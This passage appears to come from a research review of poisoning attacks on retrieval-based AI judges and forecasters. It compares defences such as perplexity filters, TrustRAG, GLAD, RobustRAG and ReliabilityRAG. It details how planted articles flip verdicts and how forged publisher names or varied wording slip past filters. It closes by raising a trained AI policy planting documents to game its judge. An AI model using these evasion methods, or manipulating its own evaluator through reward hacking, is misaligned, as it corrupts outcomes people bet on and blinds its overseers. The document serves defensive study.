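Credibility weights can also harm sources that have done nothing wrong. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give "unknown" a prior of 0.35, below the 0.40 for posts by ordinary users. A genuine local newspaper that the system didn't recognise would rank behind a Reddit comment equally similar to the query. CONFACT marks a publisher's background as missing if the ratings site doesn't cover it. Ge and colleagues tried to fill these gaps by having a model look up each unrated publisher and write a summary, but this brought no clear improvement. The four people in their test did slightly worse with the summaries (48.5 percent) than with expert ratings alone.

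An unknown source shouldn't automatically count as a bad one, but the right weight depends on how many attackers are active. Suppose honest unknown pages are right 90 percent of the time and planted ones are always wrong. If a third of the unknown pages about the bridge are planted, an unknown page is right 60 percent of the time and gets a weight of 0.41. If half are planted, it is right 45 percent of the time and gets a weight of −0.20, so the judge should lean slightly against its claims. When a question attracts an attacker and few reporters, this rule would hurt honest local pages most, although they may be the only ones with the facts.

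Information about the particular page would help the judge more than a better average would. The judge could check whether the site existed before anyone asked the question, or whether the council's own website links to it. The operator of a private collection can set up an authenticated process for admitting new documents, as He recommends for building regulations, so that a genuine amendment doesn't stay off the list for long. On the open web, a judge may find nothing about a small site beyond what its owner chose to publish. A judge that has only such pages has good reason to answer "not enough information", even if one of them is right.

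## Does filtering or isolating documents protect the judge?

A judge that cannot establish where a page came from can still discard documents that look planted, or read each document separately so that one bad page affects only one answer. Filters do well against the attacks they were built for but much worse against others, and some discard a large share of the honest evidence. Reading documents separately comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee holds only when several honest pages each answer the question, and a judge ruling on a small local event rarely has them.

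### Filtering by odd wording

A perplexity filter removes text that a language model predicts poorly. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity is 20. The filter drops any text above a chosen threshold. This suits the nonsense passages that Zhong and colleagues planted, but a report that a language model wrote in fluent news style gives the filter little to catch.

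Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks against seven defences, including the perplexity filter. In their standard set-up, GPT-4o-mini answered 100 questions after reading five retrieved texts for each. On Natural Questions (NQ), the filter removed almost none of the honest texts or PoisonedRAG's planted ones, and the attack's success rate went from 62 to 60 percent. Zou and colleagues had tried a stricter threshold and lost many honest texts, so choosing a threshold involves a trade-off between removing planted texts and keeping honest ones.

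The filter's results also varied between collections. Against AgentPoison, an attack that tunes part of its text by computer, the filter caught every planted text on HotpotQA and removed 7 percent of the honest ones, but on NQ it missed every planted text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the filter's weakness to the variety of writing in a large collection, which makes it hard to set a single threshold. A related filter, which looks for texts with unusually long embedding vectors, did no better against PoisonedRAG.

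### Filtering texts that look alike

TrustRAG sorts the retrieved texts into clusters by their embeddings and removes those it flags as suspicious. An attacker often plants several texts for one question, and texts that argue for the same false answer tend to resemble one another, so they are likely to end up in the same cluster. The model then answers from the remaining texts and what it learned in training.

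Against PoisonedRAG on NQ, TrustRAG removed practically all the planted texts and cut the attack's success rate from 62 to 5 percent. It removed only 3 percent of the honest texts, but this understates the problem because about 96 percent of the retrieved texts were planted, leaving few honest ones to remove. The Phantom attack is a fairer test because the retriever almost never returned its planted texts in this set-up, so nearly all the retrieved texts were honest. TrustRAG still removed 26 percent of the honest texts on NQ and up to 50 percent on the four other standard datasets.

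The losses grew when honest texts agreed with one another. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write extra texts supporting the correct answer, each beginning with the question. With five of these texts per question in the NQ collection, TrustRAG removed 78 to 100 percent of the honest texts, depending on the attack. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Honest texts added per question | No attack, no defence | PoisonedRAG, no defence | PoisonedRAG, with TrustRAG |
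|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 27% | 68% |
| 5 | 98% | 65% | 71% |
| 30 | 98% | 89% | 73% |

With 30 honest texts added, the system did better without the filter. TrustRAG's accuracy hardly changes from row to row, probably because the model was mostly answering from memory by then. An outcome judge usually couldn't do that, because it has no memory of the event.

Near-identical text is an unreliable sign of an attack on the open web, because ten newspapers reprinting an accurate press release could look much like one attacker with ten pages. It also can't reveal a single planted text, which was enough for CorruptRAG.

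### Filtering by word counts and learned features

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the observation that a PoisonedRAG text is packed with words from the question and the false answer. Their first filter, FilterRAG, has a small model answer the question $q$ from one document $d$ alone, which gives an answer $a$. It then computes a density,

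$$\mathrm{density}(d) = \frac{\sum_{w \in (q \oplus a)\cap d}\mathrm{Freq}(w,d)}{\mathrm{UniqueWords}(d)}.$$

The numerator is the number of times the document uses words close in meaning to those in the question or the answer, and the denominator is the number of different words in the document. A document with 50 different words and 15 such uses has a density of 0.30. The default cutoff is 0.2, so FilterRAG would drop it.

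The next table shows how the cutoff affected results on MS-MARCO with GPT-4. Without a filter, 82.5 percent of the texts that reached GPT-4 were planted, and it answered 17.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 85.1 percent when there was no attack.

| Cutoff | Planted share of the texts passed on | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 76.4% |
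| 0.4 | 54.0% | 46.2% |

Edemacu and colleagues do not report what share of honest texts the filter removed, but they attribute the low accuracy at the strictest cutoff to those removals. To avoid choosing a cutoff by hand, they trained a classifier on the density and three other features, including perplexity. This version, ML-FilterRAG, left 4.5 percent planted texts and got 84.9 percent of answers right.

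These results are good, but the test was easy. For each question, the system fetched two planted and two honest texts and passed two of the four on, so a perfect filter always had exactly enough honest text. The researchers also trained the classifier on imitations of the attack they later tested it against, and they tested neither filter on any attack except PoisonedRAG.

This filter might also remove some of the judge's best evidence, because the self-contained style that made honest pages more effective in Chang and colleagues' experiments would probably raise those pages' density.

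### Detecting contaminated evidence in a fact-checker

Qazi and colleagues tested filters on two collections of fact-checked claims, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW. A language model wrote five false sentences for each training claim, and these made up 3.1 percent of the evidence in RAWFC and 7.4 percent in LIAR-RAW. Their own filter, GLAD, scores each of 20 retrieved sentences by how close its embedding is, on average, to those of the other 19 and by whether its vocabulary sets it apart from the largest group of sentences. GLAD weights the two measures equally and discards the ten most suspicious sentences.

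| Filter | Planted sentences caught |
|---|---|
| GLAD | 70–86% |
| Embedding sign alone | 57–78% |
| TrustRAG | 54–72% |
| RAGDefender | 27–38% |
| Vocabulary sign alone | 17–27% |

GLAD always discards half the sentences, so discarding ten at random would catch about 50 percent of the planted ones. GLAD caught 70 to 72 percent on LIAR-RAW, a modest gain over chance, and 85 to 86 percent on RAWFC, a larger gain. The vocabulary sign alone did worse than chance because it mostly removed honest sentences. RAGDefender's reported detection accuracy was 94 percent, but against a different kind of attack.

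The study doesn't report what share of honest sentences GLAD removes, but on clean evidence it must remove half of them. This did little harm to the fact-checker, whose F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that balances wrong and missed verdicts) changed by at most 0.012. The web evidence on these claims is evidently repetitive enough to lose ten sentences without much effect. But if only the council's notice described the bridge on 30 June, a filter that discards whatever differs from the rest could remove the only sentence the judge needed.

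Planting evidence in LIAR-RAW lowered the fact-checker's F1 from about 0.27 to 0.14, and filtering with GLAD raised it back to about 0.24. But the planted sentences were only in the fact-checker's training evidence, and its test evidence was clean. The recovery therefore shows that GLAD can clean training data, but not how well it would protect a judge that reads a planted page while ruling.

### One document, one vote

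Isolation does not require anyone to recognise a planted document. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RobustRAG, which follows a principle called isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the question separately from each document or small group of documents, without seeing the others, and the system then combines the answers. A planted document affects only the answer drawn from its own group, whatever it says, even if it claims that every other source is out of date.

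For a judge with a fixed list of verdicts, combining the answers can be a simple majority vote. Suppose the leading verdict has $n_1$ votes, the runner-up has $n_2$, and an attacker can replace $m$ documents. At worst, every replacement takes a vote from the leader and gives one to the runner-up, so the verdict is safe when

$$n_1 - m > n_2 + m.$$

If ten documents split 8 to 1 for "not finished", with one abstaining, the verdict stands after any three are replaced, because the vote is then at worst 5 to 4. Replacing four can reverse the verdict by making the vote 4 to 5.

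An attacker who can only add pages has less power, because each new page replaces the lowest-ranked one. If four planted pages replace the abstainer, the dissenter and two of the eight, the vote is 6 to 4 and the verdict stays the same.

The guarantee that the verdict won't change holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the whole method, but the verdict can still be wrong. If careless and outdated pages already outvote the council's notice, isolation protects the wrong verdict just as it would the right one.

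Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of questions the system is sure to answer correctly whatever the attacker writes. They used ten Google results per question and let the attacker control one. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, Mistral 7B answered 81 percent correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 71 percent. When it wrote its own short answers to news questions, the figures were 71 and 38 percent. The gap is wider for written answers partly because a program can't easily recognize that "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer.

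For written answers, RobustRAG counts keywords. It lists the distinct keywords in each separate answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer from those keywords alone. One planted document can add at most one to any keyword's count. Another version adds up the model's next-word probabilities across documents, which limits each document's influence in a similar way.

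In tests, actual attacks on one of the ten passages succeeded at most 15 percent of the time, compared with up to 100 percent without the defence. Certified accuracy falls as the attacker controls more passages and reaches zero at five out of ten.

### What isolation costs

Some verdicts need facts from more than one document. Suppose the repair contract defines "finished" as all lanes open, and the council's notice lists one lane as closed. A judge that reads the two together can rule "not finished", but one that reads each document separately may abstain on both and get a complete answer only from the planted report. Wu and colleagues found this kind of imbalance when they had GPT-4o judge passages one at a time, and their attack's success rate went up.

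Abstentions also shrink the margin that the guarantee depends on. If three of ten documents indicate "not finished" and the other seven abstain, an attacker must replace two documents to change the verdict. If only one document is informative, replacing that one is enough. Zhang and colleagues found that for most questions in the NQ collection, only one of the top five results supported the correct answer.

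Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. For harder questions, they suggest splitting the question into parts and voting on each part. Another option is to put more passages in each group, so the model can combine facts within a group. With three passages per group, a version of RobustRAG that had lost 7 points of accuracy on clean news questions lost none. But ten passages make only four such groups, and two planted passages could affect half of them, so certified accuracy fell.

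The benchmark suggests that RobustRAG loses more accuracy on clean evidence than Xiang and colleagues found. In its Phantom tests, where almost no planted text reached the model, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 12 to 26 points across the five standard datasets. In most of these cases the system returned "I don't know" instead of an answer. The benchmark used only questions that the undefended system didn't refuse, which exaggerates the loss somewhat. It also retrieved five texts per question, whereas Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten from Google, so fewer of its documents were likely to contain an answer.

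Counting each document as one vote does the most harm to true reports that few sources carry. If nine outlets repeat a contractor's claim that a bridge is open, and one reporter visits and finds a lane closed, the reporter is outvoted 9 to 1. The judge could give the reporter more weight, but then anyone who can pass as the reporter gets that weight too.

### Using search rank to break ties

*ReliabilityRAG*, which shares three authors with RobustRAG, tries to recover what isolation loses. The method of Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, has four steps:

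1. The model answers the question from each document separately. Documents that yield "I don't know" drop out.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradiction.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The model reads the documents in that set together and gives the final answer.

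The last step lets the model combine details again, which helps with long answers. It doesn't help with the contract and the notice, because the first step could remove both.

The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o-mini on NQ with ten documents, one of which contained a prompt injection.

| Defence | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
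| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced performance when there was no attack. Shen and colleagues report that planted falsehoods gave similar results. For larger searches, they draw small samples of documents, favouring those ranked higher, and apply the same procedure to the samples' answers. With their settings of 50 documents and two per sample, the first-ranked document appears in about 19 percent of samples and the fiftieth in about 0.1 percent.

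The method also comes with a proof that, if the attacker controls no more than a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker rarely errs, the chance that a planted document gets into the chosen set shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows. For ten documents with two planted, the checker would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 6 percent of honest pairs as contradictory, and the proof gives no definite probability for so few documents. The study's checker mislabels about 9 percent of pairs on a standard test and 30 percent on a deliberately hard one, though not all of those errors are false or missed contradictions.

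An attacker might also avoid an open contradiction. A planted report could accept that one lane was closed in July but describe the closure as routine work after the repair was finished. Shen and colleagues argue that an attack is useless unless it produces a different answer, so the checker has something to find. Their argument is convincing for a choice between "finished" and "not finished", but less convincing for a long written justification.

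Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it, while Shen and colleagues argue that search engine developers have spent more than two decades learning to resist such manipulation. Shen and colleagues are probably right for well-covered topics. In the bridge example, suppose the March story and the blog post drop out, leaving only the notice and the planted report, which conflict. Rank then breaks the tie, and the report's author can copy the wording of the question to raise its rank. In a private collection, rank often measures only similarity to the query, which PoisonedRAG is designed to maximise.

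### How do the defences compare?

The benchmark tested seven defences under the same conditions, including three not yet described. Paraphrasing rewords the question before the search. InstructRAG asks the model to explain how its answer follows from the retrieved texts. AstuteRAG has the model write down relevant information from its training and merge it with the retrieved texts. The table gives attack success on NQ, with the share of correct answers in brackets.

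| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% (27%) | 94% (2%) |
| Paraphrasing | 62% (25%) | 93% (1%) |
| Perplexity filter | 60% (27%) | 94% (3%) |
| Embedding-length filter | 61% (27%) | 94% (3%) |
| AstuteRAG | 58% (39%) | 42% (42%) |
| InstructRAG | 57% (39%) | 41% (54%) |
| RobustRAG | 31% (43%) | 28% (39%) |
| TrustRAG | 5% (68%) | 3% (72%) |

Planted texts filled nearly all the retrieval slots in this test, far more than RobustRAG's guarantee covers, but RobustRAG still halved the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack. TrustRAG did best by a wide margin. However, TrustRAG, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG all let the model use its own knowledge, and these questions are about facts that a model may well remember. The ranking could be quite different for questions about events after the model's training.

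BoolQ is the closest to a judge's task because its questions have yes-or-no answers. On it, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 65 percent of the time with no defence, 25 percent against RobustRAG and 9 percent against TrustRAG. TrustRAG answered 79 percent of questions correctly under attack, compared with 100 percent for the undefended system without an attack.

Some attacks in the benchmark are designed only to make the system decline to answer. On NQ, AstuteRAG and InstructRAG cut the success rate of one such attack from 87 percent to 1 percent or less. RobustRAG cut it to 11 percent, but a second attack of this kind still succeeded against RobustRAG 53 percent of the time. A contractor who benefits from a blocked verdict would have reason to choose the second attack.

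Most of these figures come from attackers who wrote their texts without considering the defence. RobustRAG's certified accuracy is the exception because it covers any text an informed attacker could write. Qazi and colleagues point out that someone who knew about GLAD could match the vocabulary of the honest evidence, and they call testing this the most pressing next step. The adapted attacks by Thornton and by Nie and colleagues recovered some of their effectiveness against stronger retrieval systems. An operator who relies on a filter should therefore expect its detection rate to fall once attackers know how it works.

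## How do attack and defence fare when the judge rules on real events?

How much a planted document harms an outcome judge depends partly on how often the judge is wrong without one. Researchers have measured that error rate on prediction-market questions, but the attacks they have tried on such questions targeted forecasters, which read the news before an event happens. A single planted article often reverses a forecast, but an outcome judge, unlike a forecaster, may also find honest reports of what happened.

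### Accuracy when nobody attacks

Kota had three models answer each of the 1,189 Kalshi questions with "yes" or "no" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Always answering "no" would have been right 59 percent of the time. The best single model was right 82.42 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 83.43 percent.

If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time. But when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time. All three models read the same sources, and sometimes those sources lacked the answer. For a question about whether the actor Glen Powell hosted *Saturday Night Live*, the search returned ten pages about the season's hosts, none of which mentioned Powell. All three models answered "no", although he did host.

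Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and change their answers. Accuracy in this version was only about 76 percent. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others to abandon correct answers, but the models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two out of 3,567. They must have been less accurate in this version before they read each other's reasoning, so something other than persuasion probably caused most of the drop.

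Agreement between the independent models was a good guide to accuracy, especially when they were also confident:

| Vote | Average confidence | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.91 or higher | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous | Lower | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split | 0.91 or higher | 46 | 56.52% |
| Split | Lower | 165 | 58.18% |

An operator could let the judge settle the 47 percent of questions in the top row and send the rest to people. Kota worked out this rule on the same questions used to test it, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

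A more recent judge made fewer mistakes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro search the live web to settle 1,499 questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. An expert settled 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.8 percent.

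Better models may explain part of the gap with Kota's result, but Bosse and colleagues' questions were also easier to settle. They kept only questions that a checking agent was very certain another agent could resolve. Their judge also ruled at least two weeks after the last deadline, whereas Kota cut off the evidence one day after each question's resolution date.

The Gemini agents tended to accept the extracts in Google's results at face value, without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. This seldom caused errors in the test, but it would help an attacker who could get one false sentence into an extract.

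Disputed questions are harder, and it's also harder to know whether a judge got them right. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions where somebody had challenged the proposed answer. The models agreed with the final ruling 71 to 90 percent of the time. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA decided that ruling by vote, and they may have money on the result. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found nine accounts controlling nearly half the voting power in Polymarket disputes. In more than 300 disputes over a year, a voter had an open bet on the question.

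A model that disagreed with the vote may therefore have been right. Models may also have sometimes agreed with the vote because they found pages that reported the ruling. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before each vote, but an instruction can't keep later pages out of the search results.

### One article against small forecasters

Lu and Zhang attacked three forecasters, which are systems that read news and estimate the probability of a future event. They used 500 settled questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and a corpus of 17.4 million news articles. The forecasters ran on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question, a forecaster searched for 20 articles, rated their relevance from 1 to 6, summarised the best ones and took the median of five estimates.

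The attacker could only publish articles, each supporting the attacker's preferred answer without mentioning the question or claiming that it was already settled. Among forecasts that had given that answer less than a 50 percent chance, one article per question pushed 56 percent of them over the 50 percent line, five articles pushed 74 percent over, and ten pushed 89 percent over.

Some of these flips would have happened without slanted articles. When the same forecaster ran twice with no planted articles, 12 percent of its forecasts flipped. Adding five balanced articles on the topic flipped 30 percent from "no" to "yes", so the slant of the five planted articles accounts for roughly 44 of the 74 percentage points.

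The forecasters were also inaccurate, which may have made them easier to sway. Lu and Zhang scored each forecast as $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The forecaster whose flip rates are given above averaged 0.250, the same as answering "50 percent" every time, and the best of the three averaged 0.184. Always answering "15 percent", the share of questions that ended in "yes", would have scored 0.127.

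Five articles moved the average forecast by about 21 points whether they were labelled as coming from major news agencies or obscure websites. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that models clearly preferred some sources to others. The results may differ because the forecaster made its estimate from bullet-point summaries, which may have left out the publisher's name.

A forecaster with a stricter relevance filter was slightly more vulnerable. The planted articles had an average relevance rating of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for the honest ones, so the stricter filter removed mostly honest articles. Planted articles made up 41 percent of what the ordinary forecaster kept and 74 percent of what the stricter one kept. Allowing for the effect of balanced articles, the attack moved the stricter forecaster by 22 points and the ordinary one by 18. The difference in flip rates, 77 against 74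 percent, was too small to mean much. The stricter forecaster also had a different prompt.

Lu and Zhang tried three defences on the ordinary forecaster. In the table, "isolation" means that the forecaster makes one forecast from each article and one without any article, and the median is the final answer.

| Defence | Planted articles | Forecasts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five | 74% |
| Approved publishers only | Five from unknown publishers | 14% |
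| Approved publishers only | Five with forged publisher names | 77% |
| Isolation | One | 18% |
| Isolation | Five | 52% |
| Perplexity filter | Five with more varied wording | 67% |

The 14 and 18 percent rates are close to what chance would produce, but forged names made the list of 2,000 approved publishers useless. Isolation worked while planted articles were a minority, but five planted articles could control the median of about seven forecasts. Isolation also made the forecaster more accurate when there was no attack, probably because this model's forecasts became too optimistic when it read many articles at once. The perplexity filter caught every planted article written in ordinary machine prose, but only 31 percent of those with more varied wording.

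### Newer models and wider searches

Larger models follow planted articles too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets. The attacker knew only the question and published one invented news report. In one example, a false story about a $2.5 billion fine changed a forecast for Disney's shares from a 1.4 percent rise to a 2.4 percent fall.

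When the researchers put the article directly into the context, it reversed 82 percent of the share-price forecasts and 74 percent of the prediction-market forecasts that had opposed it. These are following rates that have not been corrected for chance reversals. When the share-price forecasts were run again without the article, 17 percent reversed. Among the prediction-market forecasts, 5 percent reversed when the article never reached the model. Political forecasts reversed most often, at 88 percent, and sports forecasts least often, at 51 percent.

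As a control, the researchers put a genuine article in the same position on a separate set of questions. It changed the decision in 22 percent of share-price forecasts and 17 percent of market forecasts, compared with 64 and 52 percent for a fabricated article, so the effect isn't just a reaction to an extra document. But the fabricated articles reported dramatic events chosen to affect the answer, and the genuine ones didn't necessarily do so. A true report of a $2.5 billion fine might have moved the Disney forecast just as far, and it should have, so the models' mistake was to believe the event had happened.

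In the next test, the systems did their own retrieval. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from public descriptions. Both run several agents that write their own searches. The table compares them with a forecaster that searches once. Each cell gives the share of runs that retrieved the planted article, followed by the share of opposing forecasts that reversed.

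| Questions | One search | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
| Economics | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

On share prices, the single search and the AIA Forecaster have the same reversal rate for different reasons. If $e$ is exposure, $f$ is the reversal rate with the article in context and $c$ is the rate without it, then

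$$\text{overall reversal rate} = ef + (1-e)c.$$

For the single search, $e$ was 0.17, $f$ about 0.76 and $c$ about 0.20, which gives a reversal rate of 30 percent, close to the measured 33. Without any attack the rate would have been about 20 percent, so the article added only about 10 points. Chance matters less when a system averages many forecasts. Rerunning a simple system that takes the median of eight forecasts reversed only 9 percent of its answers, so more of the AIA Forecaster's 33 percent is probably due to the article.

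Exposure was high partly because the archives were small. The AIA Forecaster's ten agents could each run six searches and read five passages per search, for up to 300 passages, and the archives held only about 2,900 to 4,500. On the open web, one article would compete with far more pages. The rebuilt systems also lacked the companies' own search tools.

Varied articles were much easier to retrieve than copies. Publishing eight versions of the same story instead of one raised the single search's exposure only from 21 to 28 percent. In a separate test, four articles covering one invented event from different angles raised it from 25 to 59 percent. A system with many agents searches for a topic from several angles by design, so it can find an article that a single query would miss.

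Reading more passages diluted the article's effect. Each agent in the AIA Forecaster read about 22 passages instead of five. When the article was forced into context, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54 percent of opposing share-price forecasts, compared with 80 percent for single-search systems using the same three models. But when run on Grok 4.20, the AIA Forecaster reversed 96 percent.

### Could the models tell that the article was false?

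Zhang and Stadie showed four models each passage on its own and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98 percent of the fabricated passages, but also 46 percent of the genuine ones. If one passage in five is fabricated, a flagged passage is fabricated with probability

$$\frac{0.2\times0.98}{0.2\times0.98+0.8\times0.46}\approx 0.35.$$

When told that exactly one of five passages was false, the models identified it 94 percent of the time. The researchers' conclusion that the models can't tell fabricated news from real news is therefore a little too strong. The models can apparently rank passages by how suspicious they look, but they can't determine how suspicious a passage must be to count as false. An operator can't tell them how many passages are false, because the operator doesn't know either.

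The models rarely raised doubts while forecasting. In the single-search system, 95 percent of the explanations relied on the invented event and 6 percent questioned it. The AIA Forecaster has a supervisor model that reviews the agents' forecasts, and in 29 percent of attacked runs it noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor's confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs with the article forced into context. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor overrode the agents in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the planted article.

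Two planted articles that contradicted each other didn't make the forecasters cautious. In the single-search systems, 83 percent of the explanations mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged on the direction. The prompt required the models to give a numeric answer, so a judge that may answer "not enough information" could behave differently. Fabricated news also sways trading agents, changing 62 percent of their decisions on average in Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026).

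### What the defences cost

Zhang and Stadie also tested two defences. Filtering removes any passage that the model flags as fabricated. Partitioning splits the archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each and reports the median, so a single article can affect only one forecast.

The filter and partitioning each stopped attacks that used a single invented article, but each failed against a different attack. The filter removed 99.7 percent of invented articles but only 35 percent of genuine articles in which the attacker had changed one fact. These altered articles reversed 32 percent of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. Partitioning failed when several articles about the same invented event ended up in different parts.

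The defences worked better together than separately. The table shows the percentage of opposing forecasts on share-price questions that reversed. Rerunning the undefended system without an attack reversed 9 percent of them.

| Planted in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filter |
|---|---|---|
| One invented article | 15% | 11% |
| Four invented articles with different angles | 38% | 11% |
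| Four versions of an altered genuine article | 17% | 7% |
| Sixteen versions of an altered genuine article | 26% | 18% |

Zhang and Stadie count the combination as beaten at sixteen articles, under a rule they fixed in advance. That test covered only 42 questions, and the gap between 18 percent and the 9 percent from chance could be random variation.

The combined defences had serious drawbacks on days without an attack. They changed 29 percent of decisions, compared with 9 percent for a plain rerun, and discarded 39 percent of the genuine passages. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62 to 76 percent, and each forecast took 48 model calls. Partitioning also needs control of the index, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have.

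An outcome judge would probably lose genuine evidence to this filter too. A model has no memory of events after its training, so it can't use memory to tell real new stories from invented ones. Used alone, the filter removed 47 percent of genuine new articles. In the bridge case, it might discard the council's notice.

### Ruling after the event

Both forecasting studies kept reports of the outcome away from the models. Lu and Zhang used only articles that a crawler had collected before the forecast date, and Zhang and Stadie removed passages that described later outcomes. A fair test of forecasting requires this, but it also means that no honest document could directly contradict the attacker's prediction.

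An outcome judge searches later, when genuine reports on the event may exist. Zhang and Stadie's results on questions about whether a price would pass a certain level suggest how much such reports could help. The archive held many genuine price reports, which outranked the planted article, and the single-search forecaster retrieved the article in only 5 percent of runs. When the researchers forced it into context, it reversed 88 percent of opposing forecasts. The genuine reports therefore protected the forecaster by keeping the article out of its context. These figures are rough because there were only 19 such questions.

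The attacker also has an advantage after the event, because a planted report can state the false outcome directly. Neither study's attacker was supposed to do that. When Zhang and Stadie let the share-price articles state their conclusion, the proportion of changed decisions rose by 7 percentage points. A false report that a repair is complete may persuade a judge more than a false report of good progress persuades a forecaster.

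The harm to accuracy also depends on whether the attacker writes before or after the event. An attacker who writes before it has to guess the outcome. With the planted articles in context, the share-price forecasts were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without them. Accuracy fell from 50 to 15 percent when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46 to 86 percent when it pointed the right way, so the damage did not show in the average. After the event, an attacker needs to act only if the outcome was unfavourable, and every successful attack produces a wrong verdict. An operator could detect a large campaign by checking enough verdicts, but probably not one reversed bet among thousands.

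### Which events leave independent reports?

Many reporters usually cover matches and elections, and an official body publishes the results. Kota's judge was right on 92.9 percent of sports questions and 91.3 percent of election questions. It did much worse on cryptocurrency, at 66.1 percent, and on companies, at 58.0 percent. A company may be the only source on its own plans and on whether it carried them out.

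The number of honest reports matters because a search misses many of them. Suppose a search has a 30 percent chance of finding any given report, independently of the others. With ten reports, it finds at least one 97 percent of the time. If the only report is the council's notice about the bridge, the search misses it 70 percent of the time. Most actions by an AI agent are closer to the bridge than to an election, because few reports describe them.

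Good records don't help if the search fails to return them. One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 in a period that ended on 1 January 2026. It did, and anyone could look up the index's daily values. The search returned ten forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models ruled "no". Among documents like these, a planted page would be the only one that appeared to report the actual figure. Kota suggests sending such questions to a price database instead of a general search engine.

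A question's rules can also prevent the judge from using independent reports. Gensyn describes an April 2026 bet on the temperature in Paris whose outcome depended on one airport sensor. The sensor's readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, and one trader won more than $21,000. Authorities are investigating whether somebody tampered with the sensor. As with the Myrnohrad map, a judge that followed the rules exactly would have repeated the error.

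### Has anyone planted documents for an outcome judge?

No one appears to have published a test of these attacks and defences on real events. Kota names it as future work, and Gensyn leaves manipulated data sources to a later post. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes markets that could settle from evidence the traders submit, which would let people with money at stake supply the documents. It discusses how to verify that evidence and finds standard methods unsuitable, such as rewarding people when their reports match other people's.

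Wu and colleagues' attack on fact-checkers is closer to this situation because honest evidence about the claims being checked already existed, but the models could rely partly on memory.

Kota suggests that disagreement between models could reveal an attack, since a planted page that convinces two of three models would produce a split vote and send the question to a person. Zhang and Stadie's results suggest that this would miss many attacks. On the market questions, the four models they tested followed the planted article 73 to 77 percent of the time. If three models each independently followed it 75 percent of the time, the attacker would win the vote in 84 percent of cases, and half of those wins would be unanimous. Models that share sources tend to make the same mistakes, so the real share of unanimous wins would probably be higher. If the models were also confident, Kota's rule would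 settle the unanimous cases without human review.

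## Could a trained policy game its judge through the documents it retrieves?

So far, people have planted the documents, but an AI system might start doing it too if its developer trains it on the scores of a judge that retrieves documents. Researchers call the system being trained a policy. In reinforcement learning, the usual training method, the policy tries many actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training reinforces an action even if it scored well only because it changed what the judge read. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better.

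Trained policies have exploited their judges by shortening answers, avoiding searches and padding the reasons they give. But none of the experiments described below let a policy write documents that its judge would later retrieve, so they can't show how often training would lead a policy to plant them.

### How an action changes the evidence

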